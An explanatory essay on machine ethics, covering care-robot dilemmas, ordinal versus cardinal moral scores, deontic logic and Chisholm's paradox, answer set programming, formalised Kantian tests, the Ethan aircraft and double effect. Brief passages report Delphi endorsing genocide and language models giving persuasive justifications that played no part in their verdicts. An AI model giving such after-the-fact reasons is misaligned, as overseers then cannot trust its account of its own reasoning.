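# Can AI systems tell right actions from wrong by logical inference or learned values?

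## What it takes to tell better actions from worse

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. Much of this work depends on the ability to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, or better actions from worse. This ability is called ethical discrimination, which here does not refer to the unfair treatment of groups. Researchers have tried to produce it in two ways. One is to give a system explicit moral rules and a world model (a representation of how things are and what each action would cause) and have it infer the answer. The other is to train a system on human judgements, text or feedback until it has picked up a sense of which actions people consider good or bad.

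Suppose a care robot brings an elderly man of sound mind his morning medicine and he refuses it. The robot can wait and accept the refusal, remind him again later, or notify his doctor. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a humanoid robot called Nao to handle this situation and described the work in the Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*. They saw three duties in conflict: securing the benefit of the drug, preventing the harm of a missed dose, and respecting the patient's autonomy, which the robot could violate by reminding him too often or contacting the doctor too soon. Their robot weighs these duties as numbers, though a moral answer can take other forms.

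### Classifying, ranking and scoring

The least the robot's software could produce is a classification of each action as permitted or forbidden. Suppose it permits waiting and reminding but forbids notifying. This stops the robot from calling the doctor but doesn't help it choose between waiting and reminding. If every available action is forbidden, the classification doesn't help it find the least bad one either.

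An ordinal ranking puts the actions in order from morally better to morally worse, such as remind, then wait, then notify. The robot can then pick the best action, or the next best if the man has gone out and can't be reminded. The ranking alone doesn't determine which actions are permitted, because even the best may be wrong and the second best may be acceptable. A designer who also wants the robot to tell permitted actions from wrong ones has to set a cutoff in the ranking.

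A set of comparisons must meet two conditions to be a full ranking. Here, x ≽ y means "x is morally at least as good as y".

- Completeness: for any two actions x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (both, if they tie).
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, explain why these two conditions matter, using "at least as wrong" where the definitions above have "at least as good". When both conditions hold over a finite set of actions, we can give each action a number u(x) such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). If completeness fails, the system cannot compare some pair of actions, and a robot left with only those two has no moral ground for choosing between them.

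Comparisons between actions can also fail to be transitive. With three actions and no ties, the three pairwise comparisons can come out in eight ways. Six of these are rankings. The other two are cycles, such as one in which waiting is better than reminding, reminding is better than notifying, and notifying is better than waiting. In a cycle, every action is worse than some other action, so there is no best one, and what the robot does may depend on which pair it compares first. The classic illustration is the money pump, in which an agent with cyclical preferences pays a little for each of a series of trades, because it prefers each new item to the last, and ends up with what it started with and less money.

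The numbers in Wasson and colleagues' result indicate only order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 300, 2 and 1. To act under uncertainty, a system needs what economists call cardinal scores, in which the size of the gaps is also meaningful. Suppose the robot cannot tell whether the refused drug is vital or trivial, and there is a one in ten chance that it is vital. Notifying is better than waiting if the drug is vital, but worse if it is trivial. The robot cannot combine these two rankings without knowing how much better or worse notifying is in each case.

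Scores that measure how much worse one action is than another let the robot choose between waiting and notifying. If the right action scores 0 in either situation, a needless call to the doctor −5, and a missed vital dose −100, then waiting has an expected score of 0.1 × (−100) = −10 and notifying has 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so the robot should notify. If a missed vital dose scores −20 instead, waiting comes to −2 and becomes the better choice, even though the ranking of actions in each situation is the same. But to use the −100 score, someone has to defend the claim that a missed vital dose is twenty times as bad as a needless call, which is much harder than defending the claim that it is worse.

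### Predicting people and being right

A verdict can be a classification, a comparison or a choice, and each needs a standard of correctness. Philosophers separate descriptive ethics, the study of how people in fact behave and judge, from normative ethics, which asks how they ought to. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), finds systems of both sorts. A robot that predicts what most nurses would say about the refused medicine has a descriptive target. Even if it predicted their opinions perfectly, it would be right about the medicine only when they were.

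Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make this point with an analogy from mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would credit it with mathematical competence. They compare Delphi, an earlier system that modelled common ethical intuitions, to such a system.

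The analogy with mathematics is good, but it slightly overstates how well ethical answers can be checked. A proof lets us check a mathematical answer without asking anybody's opinion. In ethics, considered human judgement is most of the evidence there is, so a system that ignored it would have little else to go on. But that evidence can mislead. A system trained to predict majority opinion in a slave-holding society would have wrongly classified slavery as permitted, however accurately it predicted that opinion.

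The Andersons respond to the problem by keeping machines in narrow domains, where they expect most ethicists to agree about what is permissible, and by withholding autonomous decisions from machines wherever such agreement is missing. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. The care robot example supports their objection. If the robot does nothing because the case is contested, it has accepted the refusal, and if it passes the case to a human, it has notified the doctor, so both ways of abstaining are actions it was already choosing between.

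### What three ethical theories recommend

Aiming at the normative target requires a view of what makes actions right, and the literature usually groups such views into three families. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Under utilitarianism, the best-known version of consequentialism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The Andersons trace this calculation to what Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill called "moral arithmetic". On the utilitarian view, the robot should probably wait if the pill is a vitamin and notify the doctor if missing it could kill the man.

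Deontology judges actions by whether they conform to duties or rules. A competent adult's refusal is then itself a reason to accept his decision, whatever the total benefits. A rule against deception would also forbid hiding the pill in his porridge, even if he would be healthier for it. Virtue ethics judges actions by what a person of good character would do. A kind and patient carer would perhaps find out why he doesn't want the medicine, and come back to it later without nagging.

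These are tendencies, and theories within each family can disagree. The Andersons work with prima facie duties, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed by other duties, so their robot may override the patient's wishes when the harm is serious enough. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* takes the consequentialist side and argues that a properly programmed artificial agent may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare by choosing an action whose expected welfare is good enough. In the Andersons' medicine case, this single duty leads to the same verdict as their several duties, so an observer who sees only that the robot has contacted the doctor cannot tell which theory it applied, if any.

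### How much of the ethics is in the machine

The philosopher James Moor proposed a scale of ethical agents, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) explains it with everyday examples. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near. A care robot programmed to email the doctor after two refusals would also be an implicit ethical agent, because its designer considered the ethics and the robot only counts refusals.

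An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically important information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor says it acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, since implicit ones are too modest a goal and full ones may never exist. He answered the objection that ethics requires consciousness by pointing out that a chess program plays well without it. He took more seriously the objection that computers lacked common sense, on which ethics depends heavily.

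The categories on this scale are not sharply separated. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines a moral agent, so one can dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict and produce language, are even harder to classify because they can write a fluent paragraph about autonomy and refusing medicine even though no programmer gave them a rule on the subject.

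The source of a machine's ethics is a separate matter from how the machine uses it. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) introduced the division that most later writers use, between top-down and bottom-up systems. In a top-down system, the designer states a theory or a set of rules, such as "never override a competent refusal unless life is in danger", and the machine applies it to cases. A bottom-up system learns from examples. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed algorithms that would search the web for what people had considered acceptable and answer new questions statistically. A year later, Marcello Guarini suggested training neural networks on decided cases.

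Hybrid systems, such as the Andersons' robot, combine the two. A learning algorithm derived a general principle from cases in which people had already determined the right decision. The principle was that the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons then programmed that principle into the robot as a rule. Zhong and colleagues caution that whether a system counts as bottom-up or hybrid depends partly on who is classifying it.

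People can inspect a system's rules. According to Yale Scientific, the designers of a robot with limited autonomy can foresee that someone might refuse medicine and program the response directly. This approach runs into difficulty when the designers cannot foresee the situation. A system that learns values can handle cases nobody listed, but it is much harder to find out what it has learned.

Both approaches also depend on perception. A rule about refusals by competent patients is useless to a machine that cannot tell a stubborn patient from a confused one. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) describes machine ethics before about mid-2022 as mostly a waste of time, because the systems of the day were nowhere near the morally informed perception that even rudimentary moral skill requires. It says this has since changed.

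### Right verdicts and right reasons

Suppose two robots both notify the doctor when a man refuses his heart medicine. One does so because the missed dose endangers him, and the other because the word "heart" usually went with notifying in its training examples. Their records will be identical until someone uses the word "heart" while turning down a vitamin pill, when only the second robot will notify the doctor.

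Both robots show moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs. Only the first shows moral competence, which means producing them because of the morally relevant features of the case. These are the properties that count for or against an action, such as harm, consent or a promise. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, credit this distinction to Julia Haas and colleagues and use it to require that verdicts stay the same when no morally relevant feature changes, and be sensitive to changes in those features. Renaming the patient or rephrasing the report should not change the verdict, but replacing the vitamin with insulin, or the clear-headed patient with a delirious one, may well change it.

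Because people disagree about which answers are right, Moor thought the most convincing way to assess a robot's competence would be to ask for its justifications and see whether they compared well with those of good human decision-makers. That proposal was sensible in 2007 but is weaker for language models, which can give a persuasive justification that played no part in producing the verdict. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

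An orderly ranking of options does not show that a system can tell better actions from worse. A robot that ranked its options alphabetically (notify, remind, wait) would satisfy completeness and transitivity. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of competence that involves weighing values. In practice, good performance alone is not enough because nobody can test a system on every case it will meet. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Joshua May is a researcher, the group regards proof of competence as probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, and would want it before anyone relied on a model to allocate organs for transplant.

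Whether an AI system can tell right actions from wrong is thus two questions. The first is whether it can distinguish them consistently when it classifies, ranks or scores actions. The second is whether it does so because of the features that matter morally. A system could do the first without the second. Both are disputed for current language models, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent reports of poor moral reasoning overstate their evidence.

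## Deriving verdicts from moral rules

A rule-based system proves its verdicts from rules and facts, using steps of inference that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose the care robot has the rule "if a competent patient refuses a medicine and the missed dose is not dangerous, do not press him". Its facts are that the man is competent, he has refused the pill, and missing it is not dangerous because it is only a vitamin. The software matches these facts to the rule's conditions and derives that the robot must not press him.

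Ordinary logic can carry out this step, but it treats "must press him" and "must not press him" as unrelated sentences, so a robot whose rules produced both would not detect the conflict. Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to formal logic, which makes the conflict detectable.

### The logic of obligation

Write Op for "it ought to be that p". An act is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (Fp = O¬p), and permitted when its opposite is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p). The usual system, standard deontic logic, takes most of its principles from the logic of necessity. It has to leave one of them out. Whatever is necessary is also true (□p → p), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains, but people often fail to do what they ought. Two axioms do most of the work:

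- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be too.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

On one way of picturing the system, Op is true when p holds in every world where everyone does what they ought.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a case that this logic cannot handle. Let h stand for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

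1. Jones ought to go and help: Oh
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(h → t)
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬h → O¬t
4. He does not go: ¬h

All four sentences could easily be true together. But the logic lets us continue:

5. Oh → Ot (from 2, by K)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. Ot ∧ O¬t (from 6 and 7), which contradicts D

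Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once somebody has violated another duty. A care robot would need many such obligations, because it will sometimes deliver a dose late and must then respond correctly. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover working from these premises could prove any verdict, including verdicts unrelated to the late dose.

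Dropping D and accepting that Jones faces a dilemma doesn't help, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. O(t ∧ ¬t) still follows from Ot and O¬t in the remaining logic. Every statement r follows from t ∧ ¬t, so by K every r is obligatory, including burning down the neighbours' house. The four sentences also don't seem to describe a dilemma, since Jones should just not say he is coming.

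We could instead rewrite the conditionals. If sentence 2 becomes h → Ot, the contradiction disappears, but the new sentence follows from the mere fact that Jones stays at home, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its first half is false. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1. In both cases, what was a substantive moral rule now follows logically from another sentence. With the rewritten sentence 2, we can also still derive O(h ∧ ¬t), that Jones ought to go and help without telling anyone, which nobody intended.

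### Conditional obligation

A more thorough repair gives the obligation operator two arguments. O(q/p) means that in any context where p is fixed, q is obligatory if it is possible. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones built a well-known dyadic system of this kind. In it, Chisholm's rules become O(h/⊤), O(t/h) and O(¬t/¬h), where ⊤ is trivially true and so imposes no condition.

Their system derives an unconditional obligation from a conditional one only when the condition is settled and the agent can still either comply or not. It also distinguishes actual obligations, which take the agent's decisions as given, from ideal ones, which don't. Suppose Jones has decided to stay at home but could have gone to his neighbours. Ideally, he ought to go and tell them he is coming, but given his decision, his actual obligation is not to tell them. These conclusions don't contradict each other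 because the system uses different operators for the two kinds of obligation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide Jones when he can't follow both. Actual obligations seem the natural choice for a machine, since they concern what it can still change. But what an agent can still change depends partly on what it has already decided, so Jones gets rid of his actual obligation to help just by deciding not to. A robot built on this logic would have to consult its ideal obligations before settling on a plan.

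### Duties that collide

Duties can also clash when nobody has done anything wrong. The philosopher W. D. Ross made such clashes central to *The Right and the Good* (1930). He argued that no single absolute principle captures morality and instead proposed a list of prima facie duties, the kind the Andersons gave their care robot. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), list these duties as fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-injury, harm-prevention, beneficence, self-improvement and justice. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at noon and on the way you pass someone drowning. Fidelity favours walking on, but harm-prevention favours stopping. If we wrote both duties as plain obligations, standard deontic logic would again give a contradiction, because you can't fulfil both.

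A defeasible rule holds by default but gives way when a stronger consideration applies, so a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. In ordinary logic, new facts can only add conclusions. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) recommends answer set programming for defeasible reasoning because ethical rules tolerate exceptions. Rules in answer set programming have the form "H ← A, not B", which means that H holds if A is true and B can safely be assumed false. A solver then computes the answer sets, which are the collections of statements that the rules support.

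The promise and the rescue fit in nine lines:

```
applies(keep_promise) ← promised
applies(rescue) ← someone_drowning
defeated(X) ← applies(X), applies(Y), conflict(X,Y), stronger(Y,X)
obligatory(X) ← applies(X), not defeated(X)
conflict(keep_promise, rescue)
conflict(rescue, keep_promise)
stronger(rescue, keep_promise)
promised
someone_drowning
```

Both duties apply. The rescue conflicts with the promise and is stronger, so the program derives that the promise is defeated. No rule lets it derive that the rescue is defeated, so the rescue is obligatory and keeping the promise is not. If we delete the last line, nobody is drowning and keeping the promise becomes obligatory again.

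A programmer wrote the line that settles the conflict, "stronger(rescue, keep_promise)". If we delete it, the program concludes that both acts are obligatory. If we also add a constraint forbidding two conflicting obligations, the program has no answer set. If we instead keep the original line but swap its two terms, the program concludes, by an equally valid derivation, that you should leave the swimmer and keep your appointment. Ross gave no complete ordering of the duties and left the weighing to judgement in the particular case, so the programmer can't copy the priorities from him.

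The word "not" also carries a moral risk, because the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false. A robot whose camera missed the swimmer would conclude that it should keep the promise.

Strict priorities are also crude. The rule as written lets any rescue override any promise, even if the swimmer is standing in knee-deep water and the promise was to deliver insulin. Dyoub and colleagues describe two medical systems, MedEthEx and EthEl, that use weights instead. For each action, they multiply how far it satisfies each duty by that duty's weight, add the results, and pick the action with the highest total. This accounts for how much is at stake, but the designer then has to defend the size of the scores and not just an order of priority.

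In a hospital example from the same survey, the verdicts depend on the rules a designer chooses. One patient is on life support and another needs very costly pain medication. The possible actions are ending the first patient's life support, which would provide organs for five other people, and delaying the second patient's medication, which would save the hospital money. Researchers formalised several candidate ethical codes and used a theorem prover to derive what each implied. A harsh utilitarian code led to both actions, and the most benevolent code led to neither.

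Everyday codes of conduct are also too vague for a machine to apply directly. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, gave a customer service chatbot the rule unethical(V) ← not_correct(V), answer(V), which makes it unethical to give a customer incorrect information. But companies also ask for empathy and honesty, and Dyoub and colleagues think experts cannot write rules that connect these words to every possible reply, so they have the chatbot learn the missing rules from cases.

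### Kant's test in a theorem prover

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law is meant to give verdicts without a list of forbidden acts. Under it, we should act only on a maxim that we could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "when short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan so that I get some easy money". In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added this test as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic inside Isabelle, a program that helps users find proofs and checks every step.

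Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when a bad maxim becomes universal. On one reading, the act becomes impossible, as promising would if nobody kept promises. This reading cannot rule out killing, which remains possible however many people do it. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, in which a maxim fails if everyone acting on it would defeat its goal.

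To prove that lying is wrong, Singh defines a maxim as a lie if its act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and its goal requires someone to believe that falsehood. Singh also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. If everyone adopts the maxim, then nobody believes the lie and the goal fails. The maxim therefore defeats itself, and the axiom prohibits it. A joke also involves saying something false, but its goal doesn't depend on anyone believing it, and Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

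Singh supplied the maxims, the definitions of lying and joking, and the assumption about trust. The formalisation takes about 100 lines on top of an existing library. Singh used a countermodel finder to confirm that Kant's test did not already follow from the base logic, and then to show that the axioms are consistent by finding a model in which they all hold. The axiom for Kant's test produces a contradiction if it covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so Singh restricts it to maxims whose circumstances don't already contain the act and the goal.

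Singh also wrote eight tests, which check, for example, that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit acts like killing. The new formalisation passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 attempt passed two, and the base logic passed none. Singh checked the formalisation against the tests while writing it, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on tests written by someone else.

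The hardest case is the murderer at the door. Bill asks whether Sara, his intended victim, is at home, and you can save her by saying she isn't. Critics have long complained that Kant's test forbids this lie. Korsgaard answers that Bill must be hiding his purpose, so your maxim is to lie to a liar, and he will believe you because he thinks you don't know what he intends. Singh formalised the assumptions behind this answer, and Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the proof, the common-sense assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition and the proof does not use them, so the system reached Korsgaard's verdict without using her argument.

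In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) builds a new logic for the same test, with operators for willing something and for causing it. One proof concerns Karli, who wants to get travel money from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The proof needs three background facts: someone else also wants travel money, promising gets you the money only if the other person believes you, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise, then at least one person does, so nobody believes such promises and Karli's won't get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise will get her the money. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible. Olson proves in a similar way that Karli may not murder a rival for a job and may not adopt a policy of never helping anyone.

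None of the three background facts is a moral judgement, which is the main advantage of Olson's approach. But the last is false, because many people break promises and others still lend money. Olson concedes that the practice of promising survives an occasional broken promise, and that the logic would need quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to express this. The proof is valid, but a single dishonest borrower would refute one of its premises. The test also permits any action it cannot show to be contradictory, so without that premise, Karli's false promise would count as permissible unless something else produced a contradiction.

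The description of the act matters just as much. Olson accepts that the maxim behind Karli's murder of her rival may pass if it accurately describes the act as destroying a collection of cells. In Singh's system, "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" also passes, because so few people are called John Doe that trust survives. Olson blocks this trick by keeping circumstances out of maxims, but then cannot represent circumstances that do matter. Both admit that somebody still has to choose a fair description, and Olson adds that this choice probably requires moral judgement.

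### An aircraft that picks the least unethical plan

The Kantian systems classify one maxim at a time, but a machine in an emergency has to choose between several plans, all of which may be bad. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype for this situation, called Ethan, which they described in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013) and developed further in a 2016 journal article. Ethan controls an unmanned aircraft. In normal flight it follows plans that obey the rules of the air. If none of these works, it gets new ones from a planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. The concerns are ranked, and violating a higher-ranked concern is worse.

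In one scenario the brakes fail on the runway, and the planner offers three routes:

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with an airport worker (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

Ethan compares the worst concern on each list and turns left. When the worst concerns tie, it compares the others. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land on an empty road or in a field with overhead power lines. Either landing would risk damaging critical infrastructure, but landing in the field would also risk a collision with objects on the ground, so Ethan chooses the road.

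Dennis and colleagues then verified the agent's choices by model checking, in which software explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a property holds in each. They used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or vanish at any moment. Whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated some concern, every untried alternative violated a concern at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. Dennis and Slavkovik write that in the 2016 version, a component that generated plans with random labels replaced the planner, so the check covered every combination of concerns.

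The designers supplied the concerns, their ranks, the flight phases in which each rank applies, and, in the 2013 prototype, hand-coded planners that attached the labels. Ethan therefore does not check whether turning right endangers the worker. It also ignores how likely or severe a violation is. If the left turn were blocked, Ethan would steer towards the worker rather than the manned aircraft, even if hitting the worker were almost certain and hitting the aircraft very unlikely.

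### What a proof guarantees

Advocates of logic in machine ethics usually claim that it offers transparency and guarantees. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues propose a separate ethical layer that moderates the rest of the robot's behaviour. The case for transparency is good. When the learned system Delphi endorsed genocide if it made everyone happy, nobody could identify the premise responsible. In Singh's system, anyone can look up which assumptions a proof used, which is how we know that Korsgaard's argument played no part in the verdict about the murderer.

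A proof guarantees only that the verdict follows from the rules and facts as written. The paper on Ethan illustrates this by accident. Its printed code for the brake failure lists the four ranks in reverse, with damage to the drone itself as the worst outcome and a collision with a manned aircraft as the mildest. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would drive straight on towards the manned aircraft. A model checker that used the same reversed list as its standard would confirm that this was the most ethical plan available.

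Recent formal work lets researchers prove more, but it does not remove this dependence. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao combined deontic logic with operators for time, so that requirements can cover behaviour over a period, and used automated theorem proving to evaluate the approach on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. *Formal Raising* itself proposes ethical verification throughout a system's development, with priorities that users can configure. This makes it easier for users to correct a bad ranking, but they can introduce one just as easily.

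Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, to verify and validate models of ethical decision-making. It also describes an earlier proposal for validation, an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This test relies on the ethicist's judgement, which logic can't prove correct.

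The facts to which a system applies its rules need checking as well. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a module that vetoes unlawful uses of force by a weapon system, reasons from prohibitions and obligations. Dennis and Slavkovik note that Arkin's team openly assumed the system could identify its targets accurately in the confusion of war, and that most other work in machine ethics makes similar assumptions without stating them. In one flawed verification they report, researchers modelled a robot on a five-by-five grid and calculated the probability that it would rescue a person walking towards danger. The results differed greatly from those of experiments with robots, largely because the modelled environment differed from the experimental one.

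*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full formal verification as unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because they contain non-symbolic components. We could therefore prove that the care robot never presses a competent patient to take a harmless pill they have refused, but we could not prove in the same way that it recognises which patients are competent.

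## Judging actions with a model of causes, outcomes and intentions

Ethan used its planners' labels, such as "collision with an airport worker", without checking them. A system with a world model could work out that an aircraft turning right at this speed will reach the spot where the worker is standing. It could also work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and whether each effect is a means to its goal or only a side effect. Applying many moral rules, such as "do not harm anyone", requires this information.

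### Representing cause and effect

The event calculus is a logic for reasoning about change. It uses fluents, which are facts that can hold at one time and not at another, such as "the trolley is on track 1". Actions start some fluents and end others, and a fluent holds until something ends it. If someone throws a switch at time 3, a program using this logic can derive where the trolley will be at every later moment. It can also derive where the trolley would have been if no one had thrown the switch.

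A causal model does something similar with variables and equations. Suppose the care robot's model has two equations: the doctor visits if the robot notifies him, and the man takes his pill if he agrees to or if the doctor visits. The man refused, the robot notified the doctor, and the man took the pill. To find what would have happened if the robot had waited, we set "robot notifies" to false, keep the man's refusal fixed, and recompute. The doctor doesn't visit, and the man doesn't take the pill.

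In records of past cases, patients whose robots called the doctor may have missed more doses than other patients, because the robots call only when a patient refuses a dose. A system that learned this correlation might wrongly conclude that calling the doctor causes missed doses.

### Double effect and the trolley

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, combined the event calculus with operators for belief, intention and obligation, and used the result to state when the doctrine permits an action:

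- F1: The action is not forbidden.
- F2: Its net utility, added up over time to a chosen horizon, is greater than a threshold γ.
- F3: The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
- F5: The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

They left F5 out of the working system because it needs a kind of counterfactual reasoning that is hard to automate.

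F4 requires a test for whether a bad effect is a means to the good one. Their test deletes from the model every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect was a side effect; otherwise, it was a means.

They tried the conditions on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who can't get off the track. In the first, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, usually set on a footbridge, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a man in front of it, which will kill him.

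F1 holds in both cases because the model has no rule against throwing a switch or pushing someone. F2 requires the total utility to exceed 0.5, and each death has a utility of −1. Either action causes one death and prevents two, so once all the deaths would have occurred, every further moment adds −1 + 2 = +1 to the total. F2 therefore holds too, unless the horizon is very short.

F3 also holds, because the system derives that the agent intends to save the two people but cannot derive that the agent intends the man's death. It derives the intention to save them from an obligation that the designers wrote in.

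The cases differ only in F4. If the model leaves out the man on the side track, the diverted trolley still misses the two people, so his death is a side effect. Without the man on the footbridge, nothing stops the trolley from killing the two people, so his death counts as a means and the doctrine rules out pushing him.

Act utilitarianism, which applies the utilitarian standard to each single action, gives a different answer on the same model:

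| | Divert the trolley | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the agent acts | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths if it does nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Is the man's death a means? | No | Yes |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | Required | Required |

The two principles differ only in whether the third row of the table matters. A world model can fill in that row, but it cannot determine whether the row should count. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which people's choices fitted the doctrine of double effect, regardless of their ethical views. The doctrine is therefore the better predictor of how people actually judge these cases.

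Their test for means is also cruder than the doctrine. It checks whether the rescue depends on the man rather than, as in the doctrine, on his death. If his body stopped the trolley but he survived, the rescue would still depend on him but not on his death. The test's result can also depend on how the model is worded. If the designer had described the switch as belonging to the man on the side track, deleting every statement that mentions him would delete the switch. The two people would then die, so diverting the trolley would count as using him. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt.

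F3 raises a harder problem, because two systems can do the same thing with different intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both cars hit the dog, but only the one without that intention complies with the doctrine. Nobody could tell which car complies from their behaviour in that one case, so checking compliance requires access to a system's intentions. A planner with an explicit goal provides that access. With a black box, people can at best ask about its intentions and rely on it to answer honestly.

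### What counts as harm

Utilities in the trolley model depend only on who dies. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that doctors care about more than that. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, because half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't cure recover anyway.

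Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparing what happened to a patient with what would have happened under a default action, in this case no treatment. The harm is the amount by which the patient would have been better off, or zero if they wouldn't have been:

harm = max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

The expected harm is the average of this over the possible outcomes. Survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the figures below assume that a treatment is as likely to work on patients who would have recovered without it as on those who would not.

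| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

In each row, the benefit minus the harm is 30 percentage points, which is the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, so an agent that only maximises expected utility will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. They suggest subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by the agent's aversion to causing harm (λ), from the expected utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8 but treatment 2 drops to 0.7. The agent needs a causal model to calculate the harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, and so survival statistics alone can never separate the two treatments.

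The simple counterfactual definition of harm gives a questionable answer when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), an assassin poisons the victim's drink while a backup stands ready to do it if he doesn't. The victim would have died even if the assassin had held back, so under this definition he did her no harm.

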